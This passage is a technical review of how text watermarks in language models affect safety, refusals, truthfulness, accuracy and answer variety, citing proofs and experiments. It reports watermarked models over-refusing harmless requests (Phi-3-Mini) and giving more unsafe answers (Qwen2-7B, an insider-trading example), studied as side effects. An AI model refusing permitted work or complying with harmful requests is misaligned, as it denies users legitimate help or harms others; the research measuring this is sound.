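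|Pr[D says "marked" when the second system is marked] − Pr[D says "marked" when it is not]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. "Negl" stands for a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ.

The Gumbel method fails this test because it repeats itself. Christ and colleagues note that Aaronson's guarantee holds only as long as no two replies share a passage of a certain length, and a tester can easily force them to. Their own construction gives each reply a fresh set of random numbers:

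1. The software starts the reply with ordinary random sampling and keeps a running total of how unlikely its choices were. A token with probability p adds −log₂(p) bits.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, it treats the text so far as a label for this reply. Two replies will almost never have the same label.
3. It computes all later random numbers from the key, the label and the position in the text.
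4. The detector doesn't know where the label ends, so it tries every possible opening stretch of the text and looks for an unusually high score in the remainder.

In this design, the software samples the opening normally, and the opening usually determines whether the model helps or refuses. A refusal with a probability of 95% adds only 0.07 bits to the total, so the watermark would start well after that point.

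The method also leaves highly predictable replies unmarked. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable watermark must do so. If a model always gives the same reply to a prompt, any change to that reply would reveal the watermark.

### Would an undetectable watermark pass every safety test?

Christ and colleagues note that an undetectable watermark can't lower the quality of a model's text, since a tester could use the drop in quality to tell the marked model from the original. The same argument extends to safety. Suppose a safety evaluation sends 10,000 harmful requests, counts the compliant replies and fails any model that complies more than 6% of the time. If the marked model failed noticeably more often than the original, the evaluation would be an efficient test for the watermark. By definition no such test exists, so the difference between the two models' failure rates must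 be negligible.

The argument covers truthfulness, over-refusal, bias and any other behaviour that someone can measure efficiently from the replies, including those that nobody has thought of measuring yet. No finite set of experiments could establish as much. But it does rest on several conditions:

- **The cryptography holds.** The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
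- **The evaluation doesn't use the key.** Someone with the key, or with access to a detector, can tell marked text from unmarked. Ordinary measures of quality or safety don't depend on the key, so they should still come out the same.
- **The software matches the mathematics.** Christ and colleagues ignore rounding errors, for example. A programming mistake could also reuse a label or change the temperature.
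- **The original model is the standard.** If it complies with 5% of harmful requests, so will the marked one. A watermark that passes in this sense has preserved the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was safe or not.

The construction is hard to use on short texts. Christ and colleagues encode each token as about 17 binary digits and mark the digits one by one, so 200 tokens become 3,400 digits. Their detector flags a text of L digits only if its score exceeds the expected score by more than λ√L. With λ = 128, a common level of cryptographic security, the threshold for 3,400 digits is about 7,500. Even if every digit were a fair coin toss, the score would exceed the expected score by only about 2,400 on average.

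An engineer could lower the detection threshold and accept more false positives, but the label would still take up the first 128 tokens of a text that averages one bit of entropy per token. A provider that used this construction would therefore struggle to detect its mark in a text just over the Code's 200-token threshold.

Golowich and Moitra (2024) later sought undetectable watermarks that also survive when someone inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. The Code requires signatories to test their marks against that kind of editing.

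#### Whether the watermarks in use qualify

Google's published settings for SynthID-Text give a single-sequence guarantee, which is much weaker than undetectability. Anthropic says Claude's watermark depends on the key and "a few words that come before", which matches the short window in SynthID-Text. Anthropic doesn't mention a fresh label for each reply. Aaronson traces Claude's watermark to his own method through SynthID, and credits Christ and colleagues with improving that method to achieve true indistinguishability.

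*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes practical tests for detecting three families of watermark without the key, including green lists and schemes that draw on a fixed supply of random numbers. To test for a green list, a tester asks the model to choose from a small set of words and varies the text just before the choice. A green list makes the model's preference depend strongly on that text, because the preceding tokens decide which words are green. An unmarked model may also prefer certain words, but its preference varies little with the text. The tests worked across seven schemes and five open models.

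The argument from undetectability therefore doesn't show that the watermarks in Gemini and Claude are safe. But failing to meet the definition of undetectability doesn't show that they make a model less safe either. For example, a tester might recognise a watermark because the marked model keeps giving the same harmless answer to the same question, which is a difference from the unmarked model but not a dangerous one. The single-sequence guarantee still rules out the average shift that a green list causes, but it doesn't establish how a model behaves under the particular keys its provider has chosen. The provider can find that out by running the marked model.

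## Experiments on safety, truthfulness and refusals

Verma and colleagues gave the same prompts to open models with and without a watermark and compared the answers. With a watermark, some models gave more unsafe answers, and one refused many more harmless requests. In two models, the Gumbel method changed refusals more than the green list did, which is surprising given the proofs that the Gumbel method is distortion-free.

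The study first appeared in June 2025, and Verma and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Models, prompts and judges

The main experiments used four models with at most 8 billion parameters: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Verma and colleagues then tested three larger models, up to Gemma-27B, and compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered without a watermark, with a green-list watermark and with a Gumbel watermark. In the published examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the software adds 2 to each green logit. The temperature was 1.0.

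| What they measured | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3,819 prompts from five test collections, mostly harmful requests | Unsafe answers, sorted into 14 kinds of harm |
| Over-refusal | 680 harmless requests that look harmful | Refusals |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly | A score from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model |
| Overall preference | 1,024 prompts from an Anthropic collection | A score from a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer |

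Safety tests should include harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program), because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that a single overall refusal rate mixes up two kinds of failure, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, and recommends measuring them on separate sets of prompts.

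### Changes in refusals and unsafe answers

| Model | Change in over-refusal | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% (green list), +43.5% (Gumbel) | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% (green list), −9.1% (Gumbel) | +1.2% (green list), +3.9% (Gumbel) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | About 0.4% | More |

Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but the over-refusal test shows that it had become more cautious about everything, including questions about Python. Qwen2-7B became more willing to answer both unsafe and harmless requests.

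Verma and colleagues don't state whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. An appendix lists Phi-3-Mini's starting level as about 100, which only makes sense as a count of refusals out of 680, or 15%. If the Gumbel watermark added 43.5 percentage points, the model refused about 58% of the harmless requests. If it added 43.5% to the original count, the rate rose to only about 21%. Verma and colleagues call the increase dramatic, which fits percentage points better but doesn't confirm that reading.

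Whether the results show a clear effect on safety for Qwen2-7B depends on whether the 3.9% rise is in percentage points or relative to the unmarked model's number of unsafe answers. A rise of 3.9 percentage points would mean about 150 extra unsafe answers, far more than chance would produce if every answer were an independent draw. But if the unmarked model gave 400 unsafe answers, for example, a relative rise of 3.9% would add only 16, and two runs of the same unmarked model could easily differ by that much.

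The green list mainly affected answers on certain subjects. In some models, unsafe answers about economic harm rose by up to 200 and those about malware by 75.

The study also includes pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one pair, the unmarked LLaMA model declined to explain how to commit insider trading without getting caught, while the marked one began "As a thought experiment" and started listing steps. Such pairs illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of its size, because at a temperature of 1.0, a search through thousands of pairs would probably also find some in which the unmarked model complied and the marked one refused.

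### Truthfulness

All four of the main models scored lower on TruthfulQA with a watermark, and the green list lowered scores more than the Gumbel method. The loss extended to some questions that can be answered correctly in many ways, such as which animals can add numbers as well as humans.

The green list's effect fits the arithmetic of the refusal example, with a popular myth in place of the compliant opening.

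Results for the larger models were mixed. Mistral-Small-24B became substantially less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B scored almost the same as before.

A single AI judge scored every answer. Its mistakes cancel out of the comparison if it makes them equally often on watermarked and unwatermarked text. But if watermarking made the wording slightly awkward and the judge penalised that, the watermarked model would look less truthful than it was. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of refusals without watermarks, used a second AI judge as a check. The two judges agreed on whether the model had complied with a harmful request in 98.7% of 32,256 answers.

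### Temperature and model size

In LLaMA-8B, the gap between marked and unmarked reward scores was small at low temperatures and became appreciable above about 0.6. The green-list watermark caused the larger drop. The invented model that opens with "Sure" 5% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 would do so only about 0.7% of the time at 0.6, so a watermark that multiplies that rate would add fewer such openings. Verma and colleagues say typical settings are around 0.7, which is within the affected range but below the 1.0 they used for their main tests.

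Strengthening the green list also lowered the reward scores.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were less sensitive to the green list on safety but more sensitive to the Gumbel method. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with either watermark, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious with a green list. Verma and colleagues conclude that being larger doesn't protect a model from these effects. The results support this for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they don't show a single trend that could be extended to much larger ones.

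### Why did a distortion-free watermark change behaviour?

The Gumbel method should not change Phi-3-Mini's refusal rate when that rate is averaged over keys. The experiment could still have produced a large change in at least three ways.

One is an unlucky key combined with the shared random numbers described earlier, which can arise when the same formatting tokens come before every reply.

Suppose a model has an 8% chance of refusing each request in one half of a set of harmless requests and a 22% chance in the other half, for an overall rate of 15%. When the model chooses between a refusing and a complying opening, the Gumbel method amounts to drawing a number between 0 and 1 and refusing if it is below the refusal probability. If every prompt shares the same draw, the model refuses no requests at a draw of 0.5, half of them at 0.15, and all of them at 0.05. The average over keys is still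 exactly 15%, but a test with one key would give a refusal rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

Verma and colleagues don't report how many keys they used, but they write that the same prompt always gives the same answer under a fixed key. Their software must therefore have used keyed numbers for the opening of the answer too. It is unconfirmed whether different prompts shared those numbers.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested a closely related effect. They used vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, which now includes a Gumbel watermark. With vLLM's default settings and one key, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer each of 600 trivia questions ten times:

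| Setting | Questions with ten identical short answers |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 36% |
| Gumbel watermark, default setting | 99.9% |
| Gumbel watermark, with a random string added to each prompt | 81% |
| Gumbel watermark, also screening out windows that overlap the prompt | 36% |

The last row indicates that the end of the prompt was linking the answers. The random strings made the ten prompts different, but most of the link remained, as it would if the final formatting tokens mattered more than the text before them. This makes the unlucky-key explanation more plausible. However, the ten prompts still asked the same question, and Guo and colleagues didn't measure refusals. Their results don't show whether a request about Python and one about insider trading would get linked openings.

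If they do, the Qwen2.5 size comparison is also less informative than it looks. The models share a vocabulary and chat format, so one key could push all of them in the same direction. Agreement among the sizes would then partly reflect the random choice of that key.

An unlucky key is less likely to explain the truthfulness results. All four main models got worse with the Gumbel method, and if each key were as likely to help as to hurt, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. The models come from different developers and have different vocabularies, so the same key would not obviously affect them all the same way.

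A second explanation would fit a consistent decline better. SynthID-Text and vLLM sample without the watermark when a window of preceding tokens recurs within a reply. The single-sequence guarantee requires this step, but the procedure that Verma and colleagues describe does not include it, so their marked replies may have differed from the model's own even on average over keys.

The remaining possibility is a programming error, such as applying the temperature twice. Rerunning the safety tests with a few dozen keys would help separate these explanations. If refusal rates scattered widely around the rate without a watermark, the key would be the cause, but if they clustered somewhere else, it would be the software or the repeated windows.

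### The proposed repair

Verma and colleagues propose "alignment resampling". The watermarked model writes two to four answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

With two answers to choose from, the watermarked models recovered most of their lost truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. With four, all the main models were at least about as truthful as without a watermark. Unsafe answers also fell, most of all in high-risk subjects such as malware. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with a green-list watermark refused slightly more harmless requests.

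Verma and colleagues tried keeping the most fluent answer, measured as the one with the lowest perplexity (how surprising a text is to the model). Reward scores didn't improve with a green list and improved only slightly with the Gumbel method. A company that checked its watermark only for fluency could therefore miss a change in safety.

#### The bound on recovery

They also derive a lower bound on how much selection helps. If reward scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the watermark lowers the average score by ε, then

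average score of the best of n marked answers − average unmarked score ≥ 0.68σ√(ln n) − ε.

The first term is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four. Two answers are enough to make up for the watermark if it lowers the average score by less than about half a standard deviation. The bound is exact for two answers but underestimates the gain for more, since the best of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03σ above the mean.

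The derivation assumes that the answers are independent. With the ordinary Gumbel method and one key, they would all be identical.

Verma and colleagues therefore use a looser version of the Gumbel method, which turns the tokens' scores into new probabilities and draws from those. This produces varied answers but is no longer distortion-free. By their calculation, a token's probability of 90% falls to about 82% on average, and less likely tokens gain. The same formula raises the probability of the compliant opening in the refusal example from 5% to 11.7%, which is worse than the green list's 9.7%. This version of the repair therefore first makes the model more likely to comply when it should refuse, then relies on the reward model to filter out those answers.

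#### Detection and cost

Choosing the best of two outputs hardly affected watermark detection for LLaMA-8B. The detector missed 6.5% of texts with a green-list watermark without this selection and 6.4% with it. For the Gumbel watermark, it missed 2.5% without selection and 3.3% with it. In every case, the detector wrongly flagged 5.9% of unmarked texts, which would be far too many in real use.

Generating two answers doubles the computation required. The user's wait increases by less, because servers can generate both answers at once and the reward model needs to read each one only once. Verma and colleagues argue that the extra computation is acceptable for high-stakes uses and small compared with what reasoning models already use to generate text that users don't see. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might disagree, especially if it could avoid the problem with a better watermark.

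### Is the comparison fair?

The study compares the best of several watermarked answers with a single unwatermarked one, but choosing the best of several would improve an unwatermarked model's results too. If watermarked and unwatermarked scores have the same spread, this selection raises both averages by the same amount, and the original loss of ε remains.

The refusal example shows how large the remaining gap could be. Suppose an answer's opening determines whether it is harmful, and a perfect judge picks the safer of two answers. The user then gets a harmful answer only if both are harmful. The table gives the averages over keys, assuming two answers under the same key use the same random numbers for their openings.

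| Method | Harmful answer with one try | Harmful answer with the safer of two |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 5% | 0.25% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| Looser Gumbel method | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary Gumbel method, one key | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary Gumbel method, a different key for each answer | 5% | 0.25% |

A green list with selection gives a rate of 2.1%, which is lower than the unmarked model's original 5% but about eight times the rate for an unmarked model with the same selection. These numbers show only how the choice of baseline can hide a loss, because real judges make mistakes and real models have many possible openings.

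The original comparison still has some value for users, because a company that adds a watermark and selection together could release a safer product than it had before. But the improvement would come from the selection, which the company could have added without a watermark.

Some of the evidence for recovery is also circular. In one experiment, Verma and colleagues chose answers by reward score and then used reward scores to measure the improvement, so some increase was inevitable. The results on harmful requests and TruthfulQA are better evidence because they use other measures.

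### Keeping several answers independent

The last row of the table suggests a simpler repair for the Gumbel method, using a different key for each answer. This keeps the watermark distortion-free and gives the reward model different answers to choose from, but it weakens detection, as any set of keys does.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that alternates between two keys during generation to make answers more varied. vLLM also offers this method. Guo and colleagues calculate that 82% of the link between answers remains with its default settings. In their trivia test, 69% of questions still got ten identical short answers.

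Guo and colleagues' own method, SOLO, keeps a list of the windows that the answers to one request have already used. It uses the watermark's random number for the first answer to reach a window and samples normally for any later answer that reaches it. SOLO also builds each window from the last two tokens plus two from further back, so that different answers reach the same window less often. Guo and colleagues prove that the answers are then exactly as independent as they would be without a watermark.

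Safety methods that choose among several answers need at least one of them to be good. vLLM's default watermark lowered the share of questions with a correct answer among ten tries by up to 21.9 percentage points, while SOLO changed it by at most 1.1. However, SOLO's watermark was harder to detect. On school mathematics problems answered by Qwen2.5-7B, its detector caught 21.9% of marked answers at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 30.6% for the default. These experiments measured correct answers, so they did not directly test whether the reward model would find safe ones as reliably.

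### Models that reason before they answer

None of the models in Verma and colleagues' main experiments writes a long chain of reasoning before it replies, so those experiments couldn't test the effect of watermarking the reasoning as well as the reply.

*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) examined how watermarking affects reasoning on medical questions, using three AI judges that clinicians had validated. Accuracy barely fell with most of the models and watermarks tested, even when the watermark was strong. But the reasoning sometimes got much worse, with invented facts and misread data. Watermarking only the final answer of a reasoning model prevented this.

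A model can reach the right multiple-choice option through faulty reasoning, which may be why the accuracy scores looked good. Faulty reasoning would matter more in open-ended work, where a doctor might rely on the explanation. Both medical tests used multiple-choice questions with a single exchange, so they didn't measure that harm. Neither tested refusals.

The proposed remedy fits the European exemption for an agent's intermediate reasoning. It would not protect everything, since the opening of the final answer can still determine whether the model helps. But if the model's reasoning ends in a refusal, the first words of its answer are probably close to certain, and a watermark has little effect on near-certain choices.

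### Watermarks trained into open weights

*MarkTune* (2025) is an attempt to improve the trade-off between quality and detectability in watermarks built into a model's weights. These watermarks can affect refusals differently from those added during sampling.

One design adds a small random number to the bias of each neuron in the model's last layer and uses those numbers as the key. In a typical language model, this would permanently raise or lower each token's logit. In the refusal example, adding 0.5 to the logit for "Sure" and subtracting 0.5 from the logit for the refusal would raise the chance of compliance from 5% to 12.5%. Unlike a green list, which would favour "Sure" after some words and the refusal after others, this mark would favour "Sure" in every conversation and every downloaded copy. A developer that tested for this effect before release could discover an unlucky key and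 choose another.

Other watermarking designs train the model to produce watermarked text by itself. Training a model further for a particular purpose, known as fine-tuning, can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers 105 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models. Some versions became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and these also differed measurably from the others at the last formatting token, just before the answer begins.

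This is evidence by analogy, since the additional training did not teach a watermark. Developers could reduce the risk by including refusals in the watermark training, and test the result by giving the watermarked and original weights the same harmful and harmless requests. If developers later find a problem, they can't turn off a mark in the weights as they could a sampling watermark, because people will already have downloaded the weights.

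### From small models to frontier models

These experiments show that a watermark can change the behaviour of a safety-trained model, and that the change can go in opposite directions in different models. But the models tested are far smaller than the most capable commercial models of late 2026, and several date from 2024, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a frontier model. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* likewise cautions that larger proprietary models may respond differently to watermarks.

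A frontier model may refuse harmful requests much more reliably. If it refuses them 99.9% of the time, a green list with δ = 2 would raise its compliance rate from 0.1% to about 0.24% on average. That increase is smaller in percentage points than the rise from 5% to 9.7%, but proportionally larger.

In a test the size of Verma and colleagues', with 3,819 harmful prompts, the same change would raise the expected number of unsafe answers from about 4 to 9, a difference that chance could hide or exaggerate. A frontier developer that ran their test and found no effect could rule out a large effect but not a doubling of unsafe answers.

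Agents add another difficulty, because one task can involve a hundred steps. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once during the task. At 0.24% per step, the chance is about 21%. These figures assume that every step gets fresh random numbers and that the agent never reconsiders. A real agent might notice a bad step and undo it, or a bad step might lead to others, and single-reply tests like these can't show which happens.

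## Experiments on accuracy, writing quality and variety

Researchers measured how watermarks affect a model's usefulness well before anyone measured their effect on refusals. Verma and colleagues cite earlier findings that watermarks reduce task accuracy by 10–20% and text quality by 5–15%. Both figures are real, but they come from tests of green lists on small models, and the first is not a drop in accuracy in the usual sense. An independent test of SynthID-Text in 2026 found little or no loss in single answers. There is stronger evidence that such watermarks make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

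### Where the 10–20% figure comes from

Verma and colleagues credit the two figures jointly to two studies, but both come from *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023), which tested three biasing watermarks on LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and OPT-6.8B. The first was the original green list. The second, EWD, marks text the same way but has a more sensitive detector, so it can use a weaker bias. The third, SIR, derives its green list from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens.

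Ajith and colleagues adjusted the three watermarks to be equally easy to detect so that they could compare them fairly. At their "moderate" strength, the detector caught 75% of marked 50-token texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. The original green-list watermark reached this strength by adding between 1.2 and 2.1 to the logits of green tokens, with 10% or 25% of the vocabulary green.

| Task | Example | Loss at moderate strength |
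|---|---|---|
| Classification | Deciding whether a review is positive | 10–20% on average, up to 100% with the worst keys |
| Multiple choice | Picking the most sensible ending to a story | About 7% |
| Short answers | Answering a question about a passage | 10–15% |
| Long answers | Translating English into French or German | 5–15% |

SIR did worse than the table suggests on classification, where some models lost 30–50%.

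These percentages are shares of a model's advantage over random guessing. If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and guessing would get 50%, its advantage is 30 percentage points. Losing 10–20% of that advantage lowers its accuracy to between 74% and 77%, while a 10–20% cut in accuracy itself would lower it to between 64% and 72%.

The worst cases have the same cause as the unlucky keys in the refusal example. If every question in a test ends with "Answer:", the software computes the same green list for the next token every time. A key that makes "yes" green and "no" red then pushes every answer towards "yes". With a quarter of the vocabulary green, 19% of keys produce that split. Ajith and colleagues found that a split with this probability could reduce OPT-6.8B to guessing on a set of yes/no questions. Multiple-choice results were largely unaffected because the options averaged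 17 or 34 words, and long options tend to contain similar shares of green tokens.

This would matter to a business that uses a language model to sort complaints into categories. The European Commission's guidelines exempt single words from marking, so a provider could turn the watermark off for this task. In ordinary chat, the loss is probably smaller than in the 50-token setting, because the EU's Code requires a watermark only from 200 tokens, and a weaker bias is enough at that length.

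Stronger models also lost slightly less. With the original green list, LLaMA-7B kept an average of 92% of its advantage and LLaMA-13B kept 94%. With SIR, they kept 79% and 86%. Ajith and colleagues did not test the Gumbel method, and SynthID-Text came out later, so their results don't directly measure the effect of the watermarks in Gemini or Claude.

*WaterJudge* (Molenda, Liusie and Gales, 2024), the other study that Verma and colleagues credit, used an AI judge to compare marked and unmarked summaries of 1,024 news articles and translations of 3,072 German sentences. A score of 0.5 meant that the judge rated marked and unmarked text equally. At the most extreme settings, the score for marked summaries fell to 0.44 with Zephyr-7B and to 0.28 with BART, a much smaller model.

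Those settings are far from what a company would choose. The highest adds 8 to each green logit, which multiplies a token's odds by almost 3,000. Molenda and colleagues also found settings at which the mark in Zephyr's summaries was easy to detect and the judge had almost no preference.

### SynthID-Text on prose and code

Dathathri and colleagues had people rate answers with and without the SynthID-Text watermark, and reported that the watermark preserved quality. Keyvan points out that those ratings concerned single responses. Google was also assessing its own product, so outside tests are useful.

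*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of Google's watermark on two open models. For prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed, which is a sensible baseline because two unmarked answers to the same prompt already differ.

On programming tasks, one model's correctness fell by three percentage points with the watermark, while any loss in the other was too small to measure. The detector did barely better than chance on the code, even for the model that lost accuracy, because code is often too predictable to carry much of a watermark. If the watermark was designed to be distortion-free, the three-point loss may be due to the particular key, the software or chance.

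In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, software engineer Sean Goedecke reports an informal quiz of ten questions, each with three answers from Qwen3-30B. Readers had to pick the answer that carried a SynthID-Text watermark. Guessing would give an average score of 3.33. The first 278 people averaged 3.92, but only because the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions and many people picked A. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 people averaged 3.4.

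After about 4,700 responses, the average was 3.44. With that many people, guessing alone would rarely shift the average by more than about 0.04. Goedecke suspects that some people still chose A throughout, which would now give them 4 points. About one person in six would have to do this to explain the whole excess over chance, so a faint ability to spot the watermark is also possible. Either way, the effect is tiny. The quiz also has only ten marked answers, and adding more readers can't make up for that small number.

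### Wrong dates in fluent text

In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks, including a green list, the Gumbel method and a version of SynthID. They looked for errors that a reader may not notice in a well-written answer, such as a wrong date. To do this, they put the correct facts in the prompt, as a company does when its chatbot answers from internal documents.

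For each watermark, the researchers counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtracted those that changed from wrong to right. Any two runs of a model will differ on some questions, so counting only the new errors would make even a harmless change look damaging. Accuracy fell with all six watermarks, generally by more when the mark was easier to detect. With the green list, accuracy fell most on numbers and dates.

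Ye and colleagues propose two ways a watermark can cause factual errors. It can favour the wrong token when the model writes a fact, or it can change an earlier word and so affect what follows. In their example of the second, the prompt gives the date of a meeting as May 12, but the watermark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting". The model then gives less weight to the date in the prompt, and "May 21" becomes more likely than "May 12".

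To isolate the second cause, the researchers turned the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token, on the part of the prompt that contained the answer. Attention to that part still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became stronger. In another test, they asked the same question first, second or last in a set of three. Watermarked models gave the relevant facts less attention when the question came later. Position mattered much less without a watermark.

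This explanation works well for a green list but less well for a distortion-free watermark, which doesn't change how often the model writes "session", averaged over keys. The losses with a distortion-free watermark may instead come from an unlucky key or inexact software, as in the safety experiments.

Ye and colleagues recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost to watermarking by making two changes. They left the watermark off names, numbers and dates that appeared in the prompt, and increased the model's attention to those parts of the prompt. The detector still identified 90% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. A provider could make both changes without retraining its model.

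### Mathematics, reasoning and other languages

Watermarking only a reasoning model's final answer protected the reasoning in the medical tests, and it also worked well in mathematics. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) describes such a method. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a DeepSeek model scored 71.34% with this watermark and 71.52% without it. Other watermarks in the same tests often lowered scores noticeably.

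*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* covers models that can fill in tokens in any order rather than left to right. In two such models, a watermark based on green lists lowered scores slightly on average. The largest drops were on exam questions, short programs and school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. There was no clear pattern across models and settings.

Some null results come from easier tests. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents a watermark for open models that caused no statistically detectable loss on three benchmarks with Llama-2-7B. Two of those benchmarks are multiple choice, the kind of task that Ajith and colleagues found watermarking affects least.

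Most of the experiments that go beyond English test translation. Molenda and colleagues and *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* both tested translation from German into English, so the watermarked text was still in English. In the latter, the best watermark scored about 9.9 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. That score is too low for the test to show much about how a watermark would affect a good translation. The French and German results from Ajith and colleagues are more relevant to European users, but they concern older models and biasing watermarks.

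None of these experiments measured tool use, in which a model writes a structured command to, for example, search a database or send an email. Most of the text in these commands is predictable, so a watermark would barely affect it. The recipient, amount or date might be less predictable, so a watermark could affect them more. A wrong number in a command could do more harm than one in an essay, and the results from Ye and colleagues suggest that numbers are a good place to start testing.

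### Repeated answers become more alike

The supplement to the SynthID-Text paper acknowledges that watermarking reduces response variety. When someone sends the same prompt several times, the watermarked answers resemble each other more than unwatermarked ones do, because the watermark reuses random numbers under one key. According to the supplement, which Keyvan quotes, this could "lower the overall quality of a system which generates many responses" and picks the best.

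#### Turrado's five answers

Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model using the paper's settings. According to Keyvan, Turrado gave the watermarked model the same prompt five times, requesting a description of an unforgettable visit to a seaside town, and four answers began almost identically, with the writer's heart still singing or dancing at the thought of a "quaint coastal town". Three of the unwatermarked model's answers opened in different ways.

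Five answers are too few to establish the size of the effect. Even if they were independent draws, four out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The unmarked model might also favour that opening. If it used the opening half the time, at least four answers would share it by chance in 19% of five-answer tests. If it used the opening 30% of the time, this would happen in only 3% of tests. Turrado's unmarked answers are too few to tell these cases apart, and the example covers only one prompt.

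The two answers differ at "sings" and "dances", then return to the same words, "when I think back". Once the last four tokens match, the watermark uses the same random numbers in both answers again, and they continue in the same way. Guo and colleagues call such shared phrases "template funnels". They are one reason a different word, or even a somewhat different prompt, may not keep two answers different for long.

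#### Larger measurements

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes a better test of variety, which collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and measures how much the answers to a prompt repeat one another. A green-list watermark still samples at random, so its answers vary more than the Gumbel method's, but it changes the probability of each answer. The study found that, at a given level of detectability, there is a trade-off between preserving the quality of single answers and preserving variety.

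Watermarks that work on the meaning of whole sentences can also reduce variety, because they make the model favour sentences whose meaning falls within regions chosen by the key. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) compared several of these watermarks by generating 300 possible next sentences for each of 100 passages and using a separate program to measure how far apart the sentences were in meaning. The average distance was 0.284 without a watermark and 0.224 with SimMark, a drop of about 21%. Another method, Random Code, reduced it by about 35%.

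#### What the user loses

This effect matters only when a person or program asks the same question more than once. The examples below use the extreme case, a Gumbel watermark with one key and no memory between answers, where repeating a question always produces the same answer.

Suppose a user dislikes the ending a chatbot suggested for a sentence and presses "retry". If the model gives that ending 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of producing a different one without a watermark, but the watermarked model will produce the same ending again.

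The loss is similar for a program that generates several answers and keeps the best. If a model solves a programming problem in 30% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will be correct 83% of the time. If the five attempts are identical, the success rate stays at 30%, and no method of choosing among them can raise it.

Asking a model the same question several times to check its confidence can fail unnoticed when the answers are watermarked. Suppose a model gives the right year for a treaty 60% of the time and one particular wrong year the other 40%. Five unwatermarked answers all agree only 9% of the time, so the user can usually see that the answer is uncertain. Five watermarked answers always agree, and in 40% of cases they agree on the wrong year.

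SynthID-Text would usually have a smaller effect than this, because Turrado's answers were similar rather than identical. But Keyvan found no sign that Dathathri and colleagues had asked people to judge several answers to the same prompt, which is where a loss would appear.

#### Restoring variety

Providers can recover variety by giving up some detectability. Sander and colleagues compared four ways of doing this for the Gumbel method, using Qwen3.5-27B and two answers to each of 1,000 prompts:

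- mixing the keyed random numbers with coin flips;
- leaving out the watermark at fixed intervals;
- leaving it out at random, at the same rate for predictable and unpredictable text;
- alternating between two keys.

Leaving the watermark out at random worked slightly better when it had to be very easy to detect. Alternating between keys did nearly as well at every level of detectability and was easier to combine with common techniques for generating text faster.

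In its medical tests, *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* left the first four tokens of each answer, less than 1% of the text, without a watermark. Repeated answers to the same question can therefore begin differently, but they could still converge on the same template later on.

### Images and audio

Researchers usually measure image quality and variety separately. The standard measure of quality, FID, compares the statistical features of two large sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Another measure, the CLIP score, estimates how well a picture matches its prompt. For variety, researchers generate many pictures from one prompt and measure how much they differ.

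A watermark added to a finished picture can't change what the picture shows. Some newer methods hide the mark in the random noise from which an image generator starts. That noise influences the composition, so reusing a key can make pictures more alike, much as it does with text. In *T2SMark* (2025), pictures made with one such method, Gaussian Shading, have a very consistent layout for prompts such as a man skiing down a hill and two giraffes in a zoo.

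*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) measured how watermarking affects the variety of generated pictures, using 60 pictures for each of 60 prompts. Gaussian Shading reduced variety by 9.1% and SEAL reduced it by 13.2%. Tree-Ring did not change it, and the paper's own method changed it by at most 1.3%. On FID, an image quality measure where lower is better, the paper's method scored between 4.75 and 5.22 across three setups, averaged over ten keys, while the others scored between 5.42 and 6.88.

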